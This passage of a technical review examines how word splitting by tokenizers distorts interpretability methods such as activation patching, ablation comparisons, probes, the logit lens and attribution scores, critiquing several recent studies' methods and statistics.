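Zhang and Nanda found that the choice between swaps and noise can change the conclusion. They patched groups of neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL while the model recalled facts. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, which agreed with an influential earlier finding that models process facts in their early and middle layers. With swaps, the peak hardly stood out. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they patched together. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, swaps gave the sharper peak, by up to four times.

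Their explanation is that noise produces activations unlike any the model encountered in training, which disrupts the mechanism under study. They found some direct evidence for this in the task with Mary and John. In GPT-2 small, a few attention heads copy the correct name into the answer. On ordinary prompts, these heads gave 58% of their attention to that name. After a swap, the heads behaved the same way, but with the two names' roles exchanged. After noise, they split their attention between the names, at 26% and 21%. Restoring another group of heads, which normally guides the copying, recovered the full logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

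Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they tested no model with more than six billion parameters. They recommend swaps wherever possible, and noise when the tokens can't be aligned or there is no similar word to swap in. A word's token count can thus determine which method researchers use, and the method can affect which layers seem important. If a study used swaps for short names and noise for long ones, a difference in results between the names might come from the method.

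### Patching by role instead of position

Researchers also have to combine results from many prompts, and the tokens don't line up when prompts differ in length. Haklay and colleagues address this problem in the search for circuits, which are small parts of a model's network of connections that perform a task about as well as the whole model. Automatic methods estimate each connection's importance instead of patching it because there are so many connections, about 26 million per prompt for Llama-3-8B on the task with Mary and John.

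These methods commonly add up a connection's importance over all positions, which avoids having to align positions but can give misleading totals. A connection that scores +100 at one position and −95 at another totals only 5, even though it matters a lot at both. A connection that scores 3 at each of ten positions totals 30 and ranks above one that scores 20 at a single position.

To see how often this matters, Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's connections in different ways and compared the top 1%. Letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the list. Adding up scores over positions, instead of taking the highest, changed 17.5%. Using the same ranking method on different subsets of the prompts changed less than 4%.

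Their repair gives every part of a prompt a label for its role, in what they call a schema. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" is the subject. In another prompt the subject is "Black Plague", and the method treats both as one position. It works as follows:

1. Divide every prompt into labelled spans, in the same order each time.
2. Estimate the importance of each connection between individual tokens.
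3. Add up the connections that run between the same two spans, and average the totals over all prompts.
4. Build a circuit from the most important connections between spans.
5. To test the circuit, translate it back into the tokens of each prompt, disable everything outside it, and check whether the output stays the same.

In tests on GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, circuits that specify token positions matched the full model's answers as well as circuits that don't, and they used far fewer connections. On the task with the years, they used orders of magnitude fewer. Part of this reduction comes from the comparison itself, because a circuit without positions must either include a connection at every position or leave it out entirely.

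The spans have to be divided at the token boundaries that matter. Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some of the schemas. Given only the text, it put all four digits of the starting year into one span. When it was also given information about which tokens affected the answer, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as GPT-2's tokenizer and the human-designed schema do. The small circuits built from this second schema were more faithful to the full model.

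Schemas also have limits. The roles must come in the same order in every prompt, so researchers have to analyze sentences that begin "When Mary and John" separately from those with the names swapped. The method adds up scores within a span, so they can still cancel there. A schema aligns different examples with one another, but the two prompts in a patching pair still have to match unless the researchers patch in averages. The names and professions in these experiments were all single tokens, so the results don't show how well schemas work when the most important word is split into several tokens.

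### Scoring the whole answer

The restriction to one-token answers is easier to lift. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) studied how two models that accept images read values from bar charts. They changed a bar's height by one step on the axis, which changed the correct answer from, say, 35 to 30. The Qwen model in the study writes each digit as a separate token, so both answers begin with "3" and a measure based on the first token would show no difference.

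Niu and colleagues use the log-likelihood of the complete answer instead. For each run they calculate a margin M, which is the log-likelihood of the original answer minus that of the altered one. The normalized restoration is then

R = (M_patched − M_altered) / (M_original − M_altered)

Suppose the margin is 6 on the original chart, −4 on the altered chart, and 3.5 when the model runs on the altered chart with an activation patched in from the original. The patch restores 7.5 of the 10 points between the two charts, so R is 0.75. Zhang and Nanda rescale the logit difference in the same way, but R works for answers of any length.

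With this measure, patching the image around the top of the bar, where the two charts differ, restored 0.78 of the margin in the Qwen model and 0.94 in InternVL3.5. Patching the unchanged body of the bar restored 0.33 and 0.49, respectively. The inputs still had to be aligned, so when the researchers changed a word in the question, they allowed only replacements with the same number of tokens at the same positions.

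Sun offers two measures that compare the model's full predictions instead of two chosen answers. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. "Next-token patching" compares the normal and patched predictions at each position of the answer, assuming that the earlier tokens are correct:

next-token score = Σ KL(normal prediction of token i ‖ patched prediction of token i)

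"Joint-token patching" compares the probabilities of all possible answers as whole sequences. For a two-token answer, it averages the effect on the second token over every first token the model might write, not just the correct one. This captures how a change early in the answer affects the rest, but the number of possible sequences grows so fast with length that longer answers require approximations.

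Sun used the next-token measure, which takes less compute, to study how Gemma 2 2B adds numbers of up to eight digits, well beyond the limit of 250 in the GPT-J experiments. This measure can't show what happens after a wrong first digit. KL divergence also counts any change in the predictions, even changes unrelated to the choice between a right and a wrong answer.

### Testing whether token counts explain a result

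Even with a suitable measure, an intervention may succeed only because the token counts happen to match. Cheng and Zhang (2026) tested this explanation and rejected it in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, a study of how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In one experiment, they gave Llama-3.2-3B five examples of repeating a word ("cat" becomes "cat cat"). They then replaced the activations at the examples with average activations from prompts about writing words in capitals. They counted the task as transferred if the model then wrote a new word in capitals.

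Replacing the activation at a single position never transferred the task in any of the 28 layers. Replacing all the activations of the examples at layer 8 transferred it in 96% of 50 attempts, but this was one of the best combinations, and the average over all 56 pairs of tasks was 16.7%.

Cheng and Zhang list four pairs to show that activations can transfer even when the outputs of the two tasks have different numbers of tokens. They therefore reject one possible explanation, that each activation must go to a matching position.

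| Activations from | Examples in the prompt | Average tokens per output | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Repeat the word | 1.8 and 2.0 | 90% |
| Double the number | Count the letters | 2.0 and 2.0 | 0% |
| Positive or negative | Opposites | 1.0 and 1.0 | 10% |
| Capitals | First letter | 1.8 and 1.0 | 0% |

They also report a correlation of −0.35 between the difference in token counts and the transfer rate. Since the correlation is not statistically significant, they conclude that token alignment can't explain the results.

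The table shows that equal token counts are not enough for transfer, because two pairs with equal counts barely transferred. But it doesn't show that counts are irrelevant. The most successful pair is classed as a mismatch, although its counts of 1.8 and 2.0 tokens are nearly equal, and the pair with a real mismatch failed completely.

The correlation is no stronger as evidence. It is negative, as the token-count explanation predicts, but it seems to come from only the six pairs in the paper's table of control experiments, which give −0.349. A correlation of −0.35 over all 56 pairs would have been significant, but with six pairs the magnitude would have to exceed about 0.81.

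Another experiment in the paper suggests that token counts do matter. Activations from the task of repeating a word transferred to a task of writing it a given number of times in 100% of attempts when the number was two, and in none when it was three or four. Cheng and Zhang take this as strong evidence that matching token counts drive transfer, and they repeat the claim in their conclusion, although their direct check found no support for it. That check was too weak to rule out an effect of token counts, but this experiment doesn't settle the question either, because writing a word three times changes the task as well as the token count. A better test would keep both tasks the same and use words of one, two and three tokens.

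### A depth effect that came from spaces

Ablation studies don't need to align two prompts, but they still average over target tokens, which can mislead when researchers compare different kinds of text. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, work through such a case in detail. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who studied glitch tokens.)

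Suppose that disturbing a model's early layers harms its predictions on mathematical text more than on ordinary prose, and that disturbing its late layers doesn't. It would be natural to conclude that the early layers specialise in mathematics. Li and colleagues compared solutions from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, with Wikipedia articles from a collection called Wikitext. They disturbed either the first or the last third of the layers and defined the damage D as the accuracy without the disturbance minus the accuracy with it. Their measure of specialisation, which they call the contextual ablation interaction, is

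interaction = [D_early(math) − D_early(prose)] − [D_late(math) − D_late(prose)]

If the early disturbance lowers the score by five points on mathematics and three on prose, and the late one lowers both by four, the interaction is (5 − 3) − (4 − 4) = 2 points, or +0.02. A positive value looks like early specialisation in mathematics.

The interaction was positive in all five models the researchers tested. For Qwen2.5-7B it was +0.0253, or about 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from 0.0211 to 0.0292. They then sorted the target tokens into five types and calculated the interaction for each.

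| Target tokens | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.0253 | +0.0428 | +0.0421 |
| Whitespace | +0.5181 | +0.8215 | +0.7155 |
| Content words | −0.0077 | −0.0076 | −0.0019 |
| Numbers | −0.0181 | −0.0055 | −0.0246 |
| Punctuation | −0.0981 | −0.1975 | −0.0350 |
| Function words | −0.0257 | −0.0138 | −0.0154 |
| All except whitespace | −0.0247 | −0.0330 | −0.0131 |
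| All, in Wikitext's proportions | −0.0121 | −0.0116 | +0.0074 |

The whole positive result comes from tokens that contain only spaces, line breaks or tabs. Without them, the sign reverses in all three models. These tokens are common in GSM8K because the tokenizers make the space before a number a separate token. In a solution that ends with "The answer is 9", the model has to predict a lone space before the 9. For Qwen, whitespace tokens make up 8.1% of the targets in GSM8K and 2.5% in Wikitext.

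This happens because disturbing the late layers pushes the model towards whatever usually comes next in that kind of text. Li and colleagues blended each layer's output with the average output at the same position across the corpus, using 80% of the original and 20% of the average. In GSM8K, the usual next token is a space. After the late layers were disturbed, Qwen's most likely token became a space at 70.5% of all positions, Gemma's at 72.6% and Llama's at 90.6%, whether or not a space was correct. In Wikitext, Qwen's most common prediction was "_and" instead.

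Disturbing the late layers raised accuracy on GSM8K's whitespace from about 2% to between 79% and 95%, because a model that predicts a space nearly everywhere gets most of the real spaces right. The measured damage was therefore negative, and subtracting this large negative number makes the interaction positive. In Qwen, the late layers contribute +0.619 to the whitespace result and the early layers −0.101. The early layers' apparent specialisation in mathematics came from a late disturbance that happened to improve the score on spaces.

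The finding held up in several checks. The whitespace effect appeared in every quarter of the texts, not only at the space after "The answer is". The researchers also deliberately put all leading-space tokens, such as "_Issue", into the whitespace group. This diluted the effect more than eightfold, but whitespace still had the largest positive value in every model.

### Different proportions or different spaces?

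The paper's figures suggest that the difference between the two mixtures of target tokens causes the positive interaction less directly than its title implies. If both corpora had GSM8K's mixture, Qwen's interaction would still be +0.0207, and Llama's and Gemma's would be somewhat higher than their original values. Unequal proportions alone therefore don't make the interaction positive. The disturbance must also affect spaces differently in the two corpora. The proportions probably contribute to that difference too, because the disturbance pulls predictions towards common tokens and spaces are more common in GSM8K.

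The total still depends on the choice of mixture. When the researchers weighted both corpora by Wikitext's proportions, the interaction turned negative for Qwen and Llama but stayed positive for Gemma, at +0.0074. Whitespace makes up only 2.7% of Gemma's targets in Wikitext, but its interaction is large enough to contribute +0.019, while the other four types together contribute −0.012. Leaving whitespace out is a more direct test for an effect on words and numbers, and Gemma's interaction then turns negative like the others'.

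### Predicting the risk from the tokenizer

Breaking down the result requires running a model on both corpora, but Li and colleagues also propose a screen that needs only tokenizers. It compares the share of each corpus's targets that is whitespace and the average number of characters per token, both averaged over the three models' tokenizers.

| Risk | Rule |
|---|---|
| High | The corpus under study has at least 4.5 points more whitespace, its tokens are at least 0.5 characters shorter, and its overall mix of token types differs by a set minimum |
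| Low | The whitespace shares are within 2 points and the token lengths within 0.35 characters |
| Medium | Neither of these applies, but the corpus has at least 3 points more whitespace or tokens at least 0.35 characters shorter |

Any other pair is ambiguous. Source code gets a separate label, because its line breaks and indentation are part of its structure.

The researchers rated the corpus pairs for risk before measuring any effect of the disturbance. They predicted an effect concentrated on whitespace for high-risk pairs and little or no effect for low-risk pairs. The predictions were correct for all nine results on new pairs rated high or low, and for six more on texts from benchmarks used to evaluate DoLa, a method that compares a model's earlier and later layers to make its answers more factual. However, the researchers set the thresholds for a correct prediction after seeing the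 results they had used to design the screen, which makes the test less strict. They describe this evaluation as exploratory.

The reversals also fit the screen's risk ratings. Pairs with high or medium risk, including GSM8K and Wikitext, gave 14 positive results, and all 14 turned negative without whitespace. Among the remaining pairs, 2 of 10 turned negative.

### How far the case reaches

In the main experiment, the model predicts the next token as usual, but the researchers compare this prediction with the token three positions ahead. Accuracy on whitespace therefore starts very low, which leaves plenty of room for a disturbance to raise it. The experiment also uses a mild disturbance, which blends in average activations. When Li and colleagues blended in activations from another text instead, the whitespace effect three tokens ahead nearly disappeared.

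Some evidence suggests that the problem extends to ordinary next-token prediction. With the original disturbance, the interaction for whitespace was clearly positive both one and three tokens ahead when measured by the correct token's logit minus that of its strongest competitor.

A different effect appeared when the researchers blended in activations from another text and scored the next token. The interaction for content words was small but positive in all five models tested this way, at +0.0086 to +0.0148. It came from baseline accuracy, not whitespace. The undisturbed models already predicted more content words correctly in GSM8K than in Wikitext, and the disturbance mostly damages predictions that were right before. After the researchers matched the corpora for baseline accuracy, the interaction lay between −0.0028 and +0.0031, and no value differed clearly from zero. Sorting the targets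 by token type alone would not have revealed this cause.

Li and colleagues built the misleading comparison themselves rather than reanalysing a published claim about early layers, so their results show how such a claim could go wrong, but not how many have. They released no code, so other researchers would have to rebuild the experiment from its description. Researchers can check a new study more easily by recording the target token next to each right or wrong prediction, which lets them break down the result by token type without running the model again.

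## What do probes, logit lenses and attributions owe to the way words are split?

Probes, the logit lens and attribution scores let researchers study a model without patching or ablating its activations. Probes are trained on the activations, the logit lens turns a middle layer's activation into token predictions, and attribution scores estimate how much each piece of the input contributed to the output. All three normally work token by token, so their results can depend on the tokenizer.

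### Probes that only read the token

A probe can succeed just by recognising the token, though researchers usually take its success as evidence that the model has computed some property of the text. For example, if the same words occur in the training and test examples, a part-of-speech probe can memorise that the vector for "_table" is labelled "noun" and score well without using anything the model computed from the sentence.

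In *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?*, Antall and Saha (2026) document an extreme case in Tagalog, which puts some grammatical markers inside the verb. For example, "sulat" means "write", "sumulat" means "wrote" and "sinulat" means "was written". Byte-pair encoding only merges neighbouring symbols, so it can't keep "sulat" as one token inside "sumulat". They built a tokenizer that takes the marker out and encodes "sumulat" as "sulat" followed by a special token for "um" and its position.

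They also built a probe to test whether small models could tell the two verb forms apart. A trivial rule that only checks which marker token is present, with no model at all, scored 1.000 with the new tokenizer. With byte-pair encoding, which has no marker tokens, the same rule scored 0.000. A perfect score on this probe would therefore say nothing about what a model had learned, and a comparison between the two tokenizers would be rigged from the start. (The zero doesn't mean that ordinary tokens contain no information about the verb form. A model can still learn the forms word by word.)

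Antall and Saha tried to remove the shortcut by altering the markers, but this also changed whether the tokenizer separated them, and that difference was again visible in the tokens. They did not count the probe as evidence.

The Indonesian probe could not be solved from any single token. Indonesian puts a word called a classifier between a number and a noun, as in "tiga ekor kucing" (three cats), and the probe had to detect whether the classifier and the noun had swapped places. The probe scored 0.903 with the new tokenizer and 0.900 with byte-pair encoding. This near tie is weak evidence about how the tokenizers compare, because the new one treated only 0.27% of Indonesian words differently.

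### Controls for token identity

In *What do tokens know about their characters*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) trained probes to predict from a token's input vector whether the token contains a given letter. As a control, they repeated the experiment with a random vector for each token, which still identifies the token but contains nothing the model learned. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. Guessing gives about 50.

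| Task and model | Model's vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Find a letter, GPT-J | 93.70 | 48.36 |
| Find a letter, RoBERTa | 86.41 | 47.33 |
| Find a letter, BERT | 78.50 | 47.08 |
| Find a shorter token inside a longer one, GPT-J | 86.56 | 70.03 |

The last row shows why the random-vector control is necessary. The probe had to predict, for example, whether "ome" is part of "some". It reached 70 with random vectors because strings like "en" occur inside many tokens and strings like "emies" in few, and a probe can learn this without any information about how tokens are spelled. GPT-J's vectors seem to add 37 points when compared with guessing, but they add 17 when compared with random vectors.

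How words are divided between training and test data also matters. Kaushal and Mahowald kept all forms of a word in the same set, so the probe couldn't learn about "employee" from "employees". They also tested whether grammar could serve as a shortcut. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so a probe that recognises adverbs can often guess the letter. A probe given only grammatical features did much better than one given random vectors, though grammar could not explain all of the models' success.

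A stricter control tests the probe on words it has never seen. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to recognise six patterns in word sequences, such as ABBA in "cat dog dog cat". They then tested it on sequences with no words in common with the training set, such as "oil pig pig oil", so knowing the tokens couldn't help. They also trained a second probe to name a visible token instead of the pattern. In the middle layers, the pattern became easier to read and the token became harder to read.

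That combination is good evidence that the first probe was not simply reading tokens. However, a token's identity could still have been present in the activation from earlier layers, because the probes read only what each layer added. All the words were single tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same layers handle split words in the same way.

### Which token to read

To probe a word of several tokens, researchers have to choose which token's activation to read. A left-to-right model computes each activation only from that token and the ones before it, so GPT-2's activation at "_mat" is identical in "I was a matron" and "I was a mat". No probe that reads this position can tell the two words apart, even if the activation at the next token identifies "matron". A study that always reads a word's first token is therefore biased against split words.

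Reading the last token solves this problem, but its activation also has to predict what comes next. A third option is to average the activations of all of a word's tokens. Antall and Saha did this in a name-recognition test because a word's first token is not comparable between tokenizers. They suspect the averaging made this test more sensitive to bad splits than their translation test was.

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared activations for English sentences and their Chinese translations, reading each sentence at its last token. Models trained mainly on English tended to switch to English after a complete Chinese sentence, which interfered with the comparison. The researchers therefore added "This represents", or its Chinese equivalent, after each sentence and read the activation there.

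The other problem arose in an experiment on program code that required the activation just before a function's argument, at the opening bracket or comma. Llama 3's tokenizer often merges that character with the start of the argument, leaving no separate position to read, so the experiment excluded Llama 3. These cases show that position can affect or even prevent a measurement. None of the studies compared a probe's accuracy at the first token, the last token and the average, so the size of the effect on ordinary words is unknown.

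### Why the logit lens needs short words

A model makes its prediction by multiplying the last layer's activation by an output matrix, which gives every token a score, and converting the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer:

P(next token, according to layer ℓ) = softmax(output matrix × activation at layer ℓ)

A logit lens result covers one token. If a tokenizer splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", the lens can show at most that the model is about to write "so", which is also a word by itself.

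In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to test whether models trained mostly on English pass through English when they work in other languages. One prompt gave Llama 2 four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur". The researchers tracked the probabilities of the Chinese word 花 and the English word "flower" at each layer. When the largest model, which has 80 layers, translated into Chinese, neither language stood out in the first 40 layers. English led from layer 41 to 70, and Chinese led in the last ten.

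Researchers searched Llama 2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations, so that the model could give each answer in one prediction. They found 139, but many of these words took more than one token when translated into other languages.

| Language | Words tested | Words of one token |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 | 139 (100%) |
| French | 56 | 31 (55%) |
| German | 104 | 45 (43%) |
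| Russian | 115 | 15 (13%) |
| Estonian | 99 | 1 (1%) |

For words that could be split, Wendler and colleagues added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word, such as "f", "fl" and "flow" for "flower". This can overstate a word's probability, because "f" also begins "fish". They also removed any word that shared its first token with its English translation, such as the French "photographier", so the remaining words are the ones that look least like English.

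Restricting the test to single tokens makes the Chinese result more reliable but narrower. Both candidates are one token long, so a difference in token count can't explain why English appeared first. But the words are mostly common nouns in short, artificial prompts, and the result may not hold for words that the model has to write in several tokens. Much of a middle-layer activation has little influence on token predictions, so Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words, not that it translates everything into English.

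The main exception was a task in which the model only had to repeat a Chinese word. Chinese then rose as early as English, while in French, German and Russian, English still came first. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the English detour is weaker where a language has its own tokens for whole words. Their Estonian results count against this, though they tested Estonian only on the smallest model. Only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet Estonian behaved most like Chinese on this task and overtook English in the middle layers. Comparing one-token words with split words within German would be a better test, because it would hold the language constant.

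### From single words to ordinary text

Wu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Chinese Wikipedia text, but had to discard most of it. They kept a position only if the next token was a complete Chinese word with an English translation of one token. Their example is a sentence that means "Today is a happy day":

| Token | Kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 今天 | Yes | A word, and "today" is one token |
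| 是 | No | A word, but its translation is not one token |
| 开 | No | Half of the word for "happy" |
| 心 | No | The other half |
| 的一 | No | Runs across a word boundary |
| 天 | No | Only part of a word |

The filter keeps one token in six. On 1,000 text openings chosen this way, Llama 3 gave the English word a higher probability than the Chinese one from about layer 17 to layer 31. The result holds for natural text, but only where a word and a token coincide, and those words are probably common ones.

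Two further analyses don't depend on this filter. In the first, the researchers estimated which language the lens's predictions belonged to at every position, whether or not they were the right words. English dominated the middle layers of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on Chinese text. In Baichuan 2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, Chinese dominated the middle layers even on English text. No language clearly dominated in BLOOM, which had a more balanced mixture of languages. The second analysis, which didn't use the lens, found that a sentence's middle-layer activations were more similar to those of its translation than to those of an unrelated sentence. The filter therefore can't explain the whole finding, although the claim that the model passes through the *right* English word still depends on it.

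### What happens when the lens scores whole answers

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, extended the logit lens to answers of any length. At each layer, they multiplied the probabilities of an answer's tokens, with the earlier tokens of the answer in the input, as in ordinary log-likelihood scoring, and then adjusted for length. For multiple-choice questions in many languages, they compared the score of the answers in the question's language with the score of the same answers in English.

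The smaller models, Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Qwen 2.5 (3B), followed the familiar pattern of favouring English in their middle layers. The larger models moved to the question's language much earlier. Gemma 2 (27B) favoured it from layer 22, Qwen 2.5 (7B) from layer 4, and Qwen 2.5 (32B) from layer 40.

This limits the claim that models pass through English. Model size can't fully explain the difference between the results, because Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters is larger than any of these models and still showed this pattern. The studies also differ in model family, training data, task and scoring.

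Adjusting the score for the number of tokens can favour a language whose words the tokenizer splits into many pieces, just as the mean per token favoured "souvenir" over "gift", and this could shift the layer at which one language overtakes the other. It is less likely to explain the differences between sizes of the same model, which share a tokenizer. The scoring could also matter because once the first token of an answer is in the input, it indicates which language to continue in. The extended lens therefore measures how well a layer can continue an answer in each language, while Wendler and colleagues measured which language comes up before the answer has begun. Both risks are inferred from the method, and the study tests neither. Reporting the first token's score separately would show whether the two methods really disagree.

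### Adding or averaging attribution scores

Attribution methods have a similar problem on the input side. They score each token, but people want to know which *words* mattered. Suppose a model classifies "The traveler lost the souvenir" as bad news, and "souvenir" has three tokens while "lost" has one. Which of the two words appears more important can depend on how the researcher combines the three token scores for "souvenir".

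| Method | "souvenir" (0.20, 0.15, 0.15) | "lost" (0.30) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.50 | 0.30 | souvenir |
| Mean | 0.17 | 0.30 | lost |
| Highest token | 0.20 | 0.30 | lost |

Summing a word's token scores is the natural choice for methods whose scores add up to a meaningful total, such as Shapley values, which divide the change in the output among the tokens. The sum is then the word's share of that change. The mean has no such interpretation, and it falls when a tokenizer spreads the word's total over more tokens. But the sum can mislead if researchers drop the plus and minus signs before adding, because random noise no longer cancels out and words with more tokens tend to look more important. These effects can reverse which words look more important, but the arithmetic doesn't show how often that changes a published conclusion.

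It is also possible to avoid combining scores. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, describe a software library that lets researchers treat several tokens as one unit. The simplest method replaces a unit with something neutral and measures the change:

score(unit) = output for the full text − output with the unit replaced

In their example, a tokenizer splits "spending" into "_sp" and "ending". Removing only "_sp" leaves "ending", a different word. Replacing both tokens together gives one score for "spending".

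This score can differ from the sum of the tokens' separate scores. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 90%, which falls to 85% when either half of a word is removed, because the other half is enough to predict the word. Each half scores 5 points, for a sum of 10. If removing both halves lowers the probability to 40%, the whole word scores 50. Miglani and colleagues also recommend replacing a word with a plausible alternative, such as one city with another, so that the model still receives natural text. Unlike in patching, the replacement doesn't need to have the same number of tokens as the original, because the researcher compares only the outputs.

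### Comparing attributions between tokenizers

When two models split the same text differently, their token scores don't line up. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ABLE*, had to solve this for 239 models, which they wanted to compare by the parts of a question that influence each model's answer. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and aligned the scores in three steps:

1. Divide each token's score evenly among its characters.
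2. Add up the characters of each word, with spaces marking the boundaries between words.
3. Give the score of each space to the word before it.

The first step assumes that every character in a token deserves equal credit. If "unhappy" is one token with a score of 0.70, "un" gets 0.20 and "happy" gets 0.50, although "un" reverses the meaning. The second step adds the characters back together, so the word's total doesn't change. The assumption therefore matters less for English text than for code or Chinese, where one token can contain parts of two units. Wang and colleagues tested only English and acknowledge that their method may lose information below the level of the word.

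Spaces could cause trouble even in English. If the character range of the token "_gift" includes its space, a score of 0.30 is divided among five characters, so "gift" keeps 0.24 and the word before it receives 0.06. A one-letter word such as "_a" would lose half its score. Oh and Schuler found the same ambiguity in word probabilities, and its effect here would vary with how each tokenizer handles spaces. This risk is inferred from the three steps, since the study doesn't compare ways of aligning the scores.

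Shared tokenizers may be another confound in the results. Wang and colleagues found that models from the same family, such as Llama or Qwen, tend to have similar attribution patterns. Models in a family usually share a tokenizer, so part of this similarity could come from identical splits whose effect the alignment didn't fully remove. The tokenizer can't explain all of it, because some specialised models were closer to models with the same specialism in other families. For example, two models trained for mathematics, Llemma-34B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, were near each other.

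### Preferences for certain tokens and positions

Attribution methods may favour some tokens regardless of what the model uses. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested this in *Explanation Bias is a Product*. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on random sequences of 20 items, such as full stops and commas, with random labels. They then used six attribution methods to identify the most important token in each sequence. Since there was nothing to learn, no position or symbol should have consistently ranked first.

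The researchers measured bias as the distance from an even spread, where 0 is no bias and 1 is the maximum. The simplest method, which uses the gradient (how strongly the output reacts to small changes in a token's vector), had the most bias towards certain positions. For BERT, it scored 0.39 to 0.53 on the three datasets, compared with 0.11 to 0.23 for integrated gradients, a more elaborate version. Averaged over all methods, ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on two datasets and the same on the third. It had more bias towards particular symbols on all three.

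The experiment shows that the scores favour some tokens and positions for no good reason. It can't fully separate the method's biases from the model's, because a model can acquire biases in its earlier training. But differences between methods on the same model must come from the methods. The link to tokenization is an inference, because Kamp and colleagues did not vary the tokenizer. Splitting a word adds tokens and moves everything after it to a later position, so a method with such biases could score the same sentence differently under another tokenizer.

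### Do tokenizers make explanations less faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used. Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, measured this with two common tests. For *sufficiency*, they kept only the highest-scoring tokens and checked whether the model still gave its original answer. For *comprehensiveness*, they removed those tokens and checked how far the model's confidence fell. They divided each result by the result for a random explanation, so a score above 1 is better than random.

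One study compared multilingual models with single-language models, using five attribution methods and 15 tasks in five languages. Explanations for XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, scored lower than those for the single-language RoBERTa models. In French, for example, the comprehensiveness score was 1.055 for XLM-R and 1.510 for the single-language model. But explanations for multilingual BERT mostly scored higher than those for its single-language counterparts, so being multilingual doesn't by itself explain the gap.

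Zhao and Aletras suggest that the tokenizers explain the differences in sufficiency and comprehensiveness between models. In English, XLM-R has a fertility of 1.32 tokens per word, against 1.13 for RoBERTa, while the two BERT tokenizers are much closer, at 1.18 and 1.12. Across languages and models, the difference in fertility had a correlation of −0.86 with the difference in sufficiency and −0.91 with the difference in comprehensiveness.

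These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they come from only six comparisons, three languages for each of the two model families, and mostly reflect the contrast between the families. The families also differ in other ways, such as how much larger they are than the models they were compared with: at least 2.2 times for XLM-R and at least 1.5 times for multilingual BERT. Size has an effect of its own, since the average deficit in sufficiency grew from 0.100 to 0.186 with a larger version of XLM-R trained on the same text.

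In a more direct test, Zhao and Aletras replaced XLM-R's tokenizer with that of the French RoBERTa model and built the new token vectors from existing ones. The table shows the average over the five attribution methods on the French tasks.

| Model | Tokenizer | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| French RoBERTa | French | 1.241 | 1.510 |
| English RoBERTa, adapted to French | French | 1.220 | 1.345 |
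| XLM-R, adapted to French | French | 1.190 | 1.370 |
| XLM-R | Multilingual | 1.049 | 1.055 |

The new tokenizer closed about 70% of the gap on both tests, which is the best evidence that the tokenizer causes much of the difference. However, the adaptation also changed the token vectors, and the researchers tried it only in French, where the gap was largest.

Tests of attributions also depend on tokenization, because they keep or remove a fixed share of tokens, such as the top 10%. If each word in a 20-word sentence is a single token, the top 10% is two whole words. If another tokenizer splits the same sentence into 30 tokens, the top 10% is three tokens, which may be the pieces of one word or fragments of three different words. Removing a fragment often leaves enough of the word for the model to recognise, so an attribution can fail the test even if it points to the right word.

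Zhao and Aletras also used softer versions of both tests, which disturb every token in proportion to its score instead of applying a cutoff. They found no significant difference between multilingual and single-language models on these versions. In French, soft comprehensiveness was 1.099 for XLM-R and 1.095 for RoBERTa. The tokenizer therefore seems to lower the measured faithfulness of XLM-R's explanations, but it may do so by changing what the original tests remove. Repeating those tests on whole words instead of tokens would help show whether the explanations themselves are worse.

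## How large is the tokenizer's effect when all else is held equal?

Comparing two released models is an unreliable way to compare their tokenizers, because the models also differ in training data, training length and architecture. Altıntaş and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose when someone misspells, restyles or otherwise alters a question. They trained two matched models, one with Qwen3-8B's tokenizer and one with Llama-3.1-8B's, and both lost 26% of their accuracy. The released Qwen3-8B lost 11% and the released Llama-3.1-8B lost 19%, a gap that any of the other differences between them could explain.

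The matched models belong to TokSuite, a set of 14 models that each use the tokenizer of a well-known model. The vocabularies range from 259 tokens for ByT5, which reads single bytes, to about 256,000. Each model has about one billion parameters, not counting the vocabulary, and was trained for 100,000 steps on the same mixture of text, about 40% English and 15% each Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

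Training starts from random numbers, and a different start can change the result, so the models also share their starting values. This is easy for the network itself but harder for the token vectors, because each tokenizer numbers its tokens differently. Altıntaş and colleagues solved this in three steps:

1. Combine the 14 vocabularies into one list, treating two entries as the same token if they stand for the same bytes.
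2. Give every token on the list a random starting vector.
3. Start each model with the vectors of the tokens in its own vocabulary.

If two vocabularies both contain "_cat", the two models therefore begin with the same vector for it.

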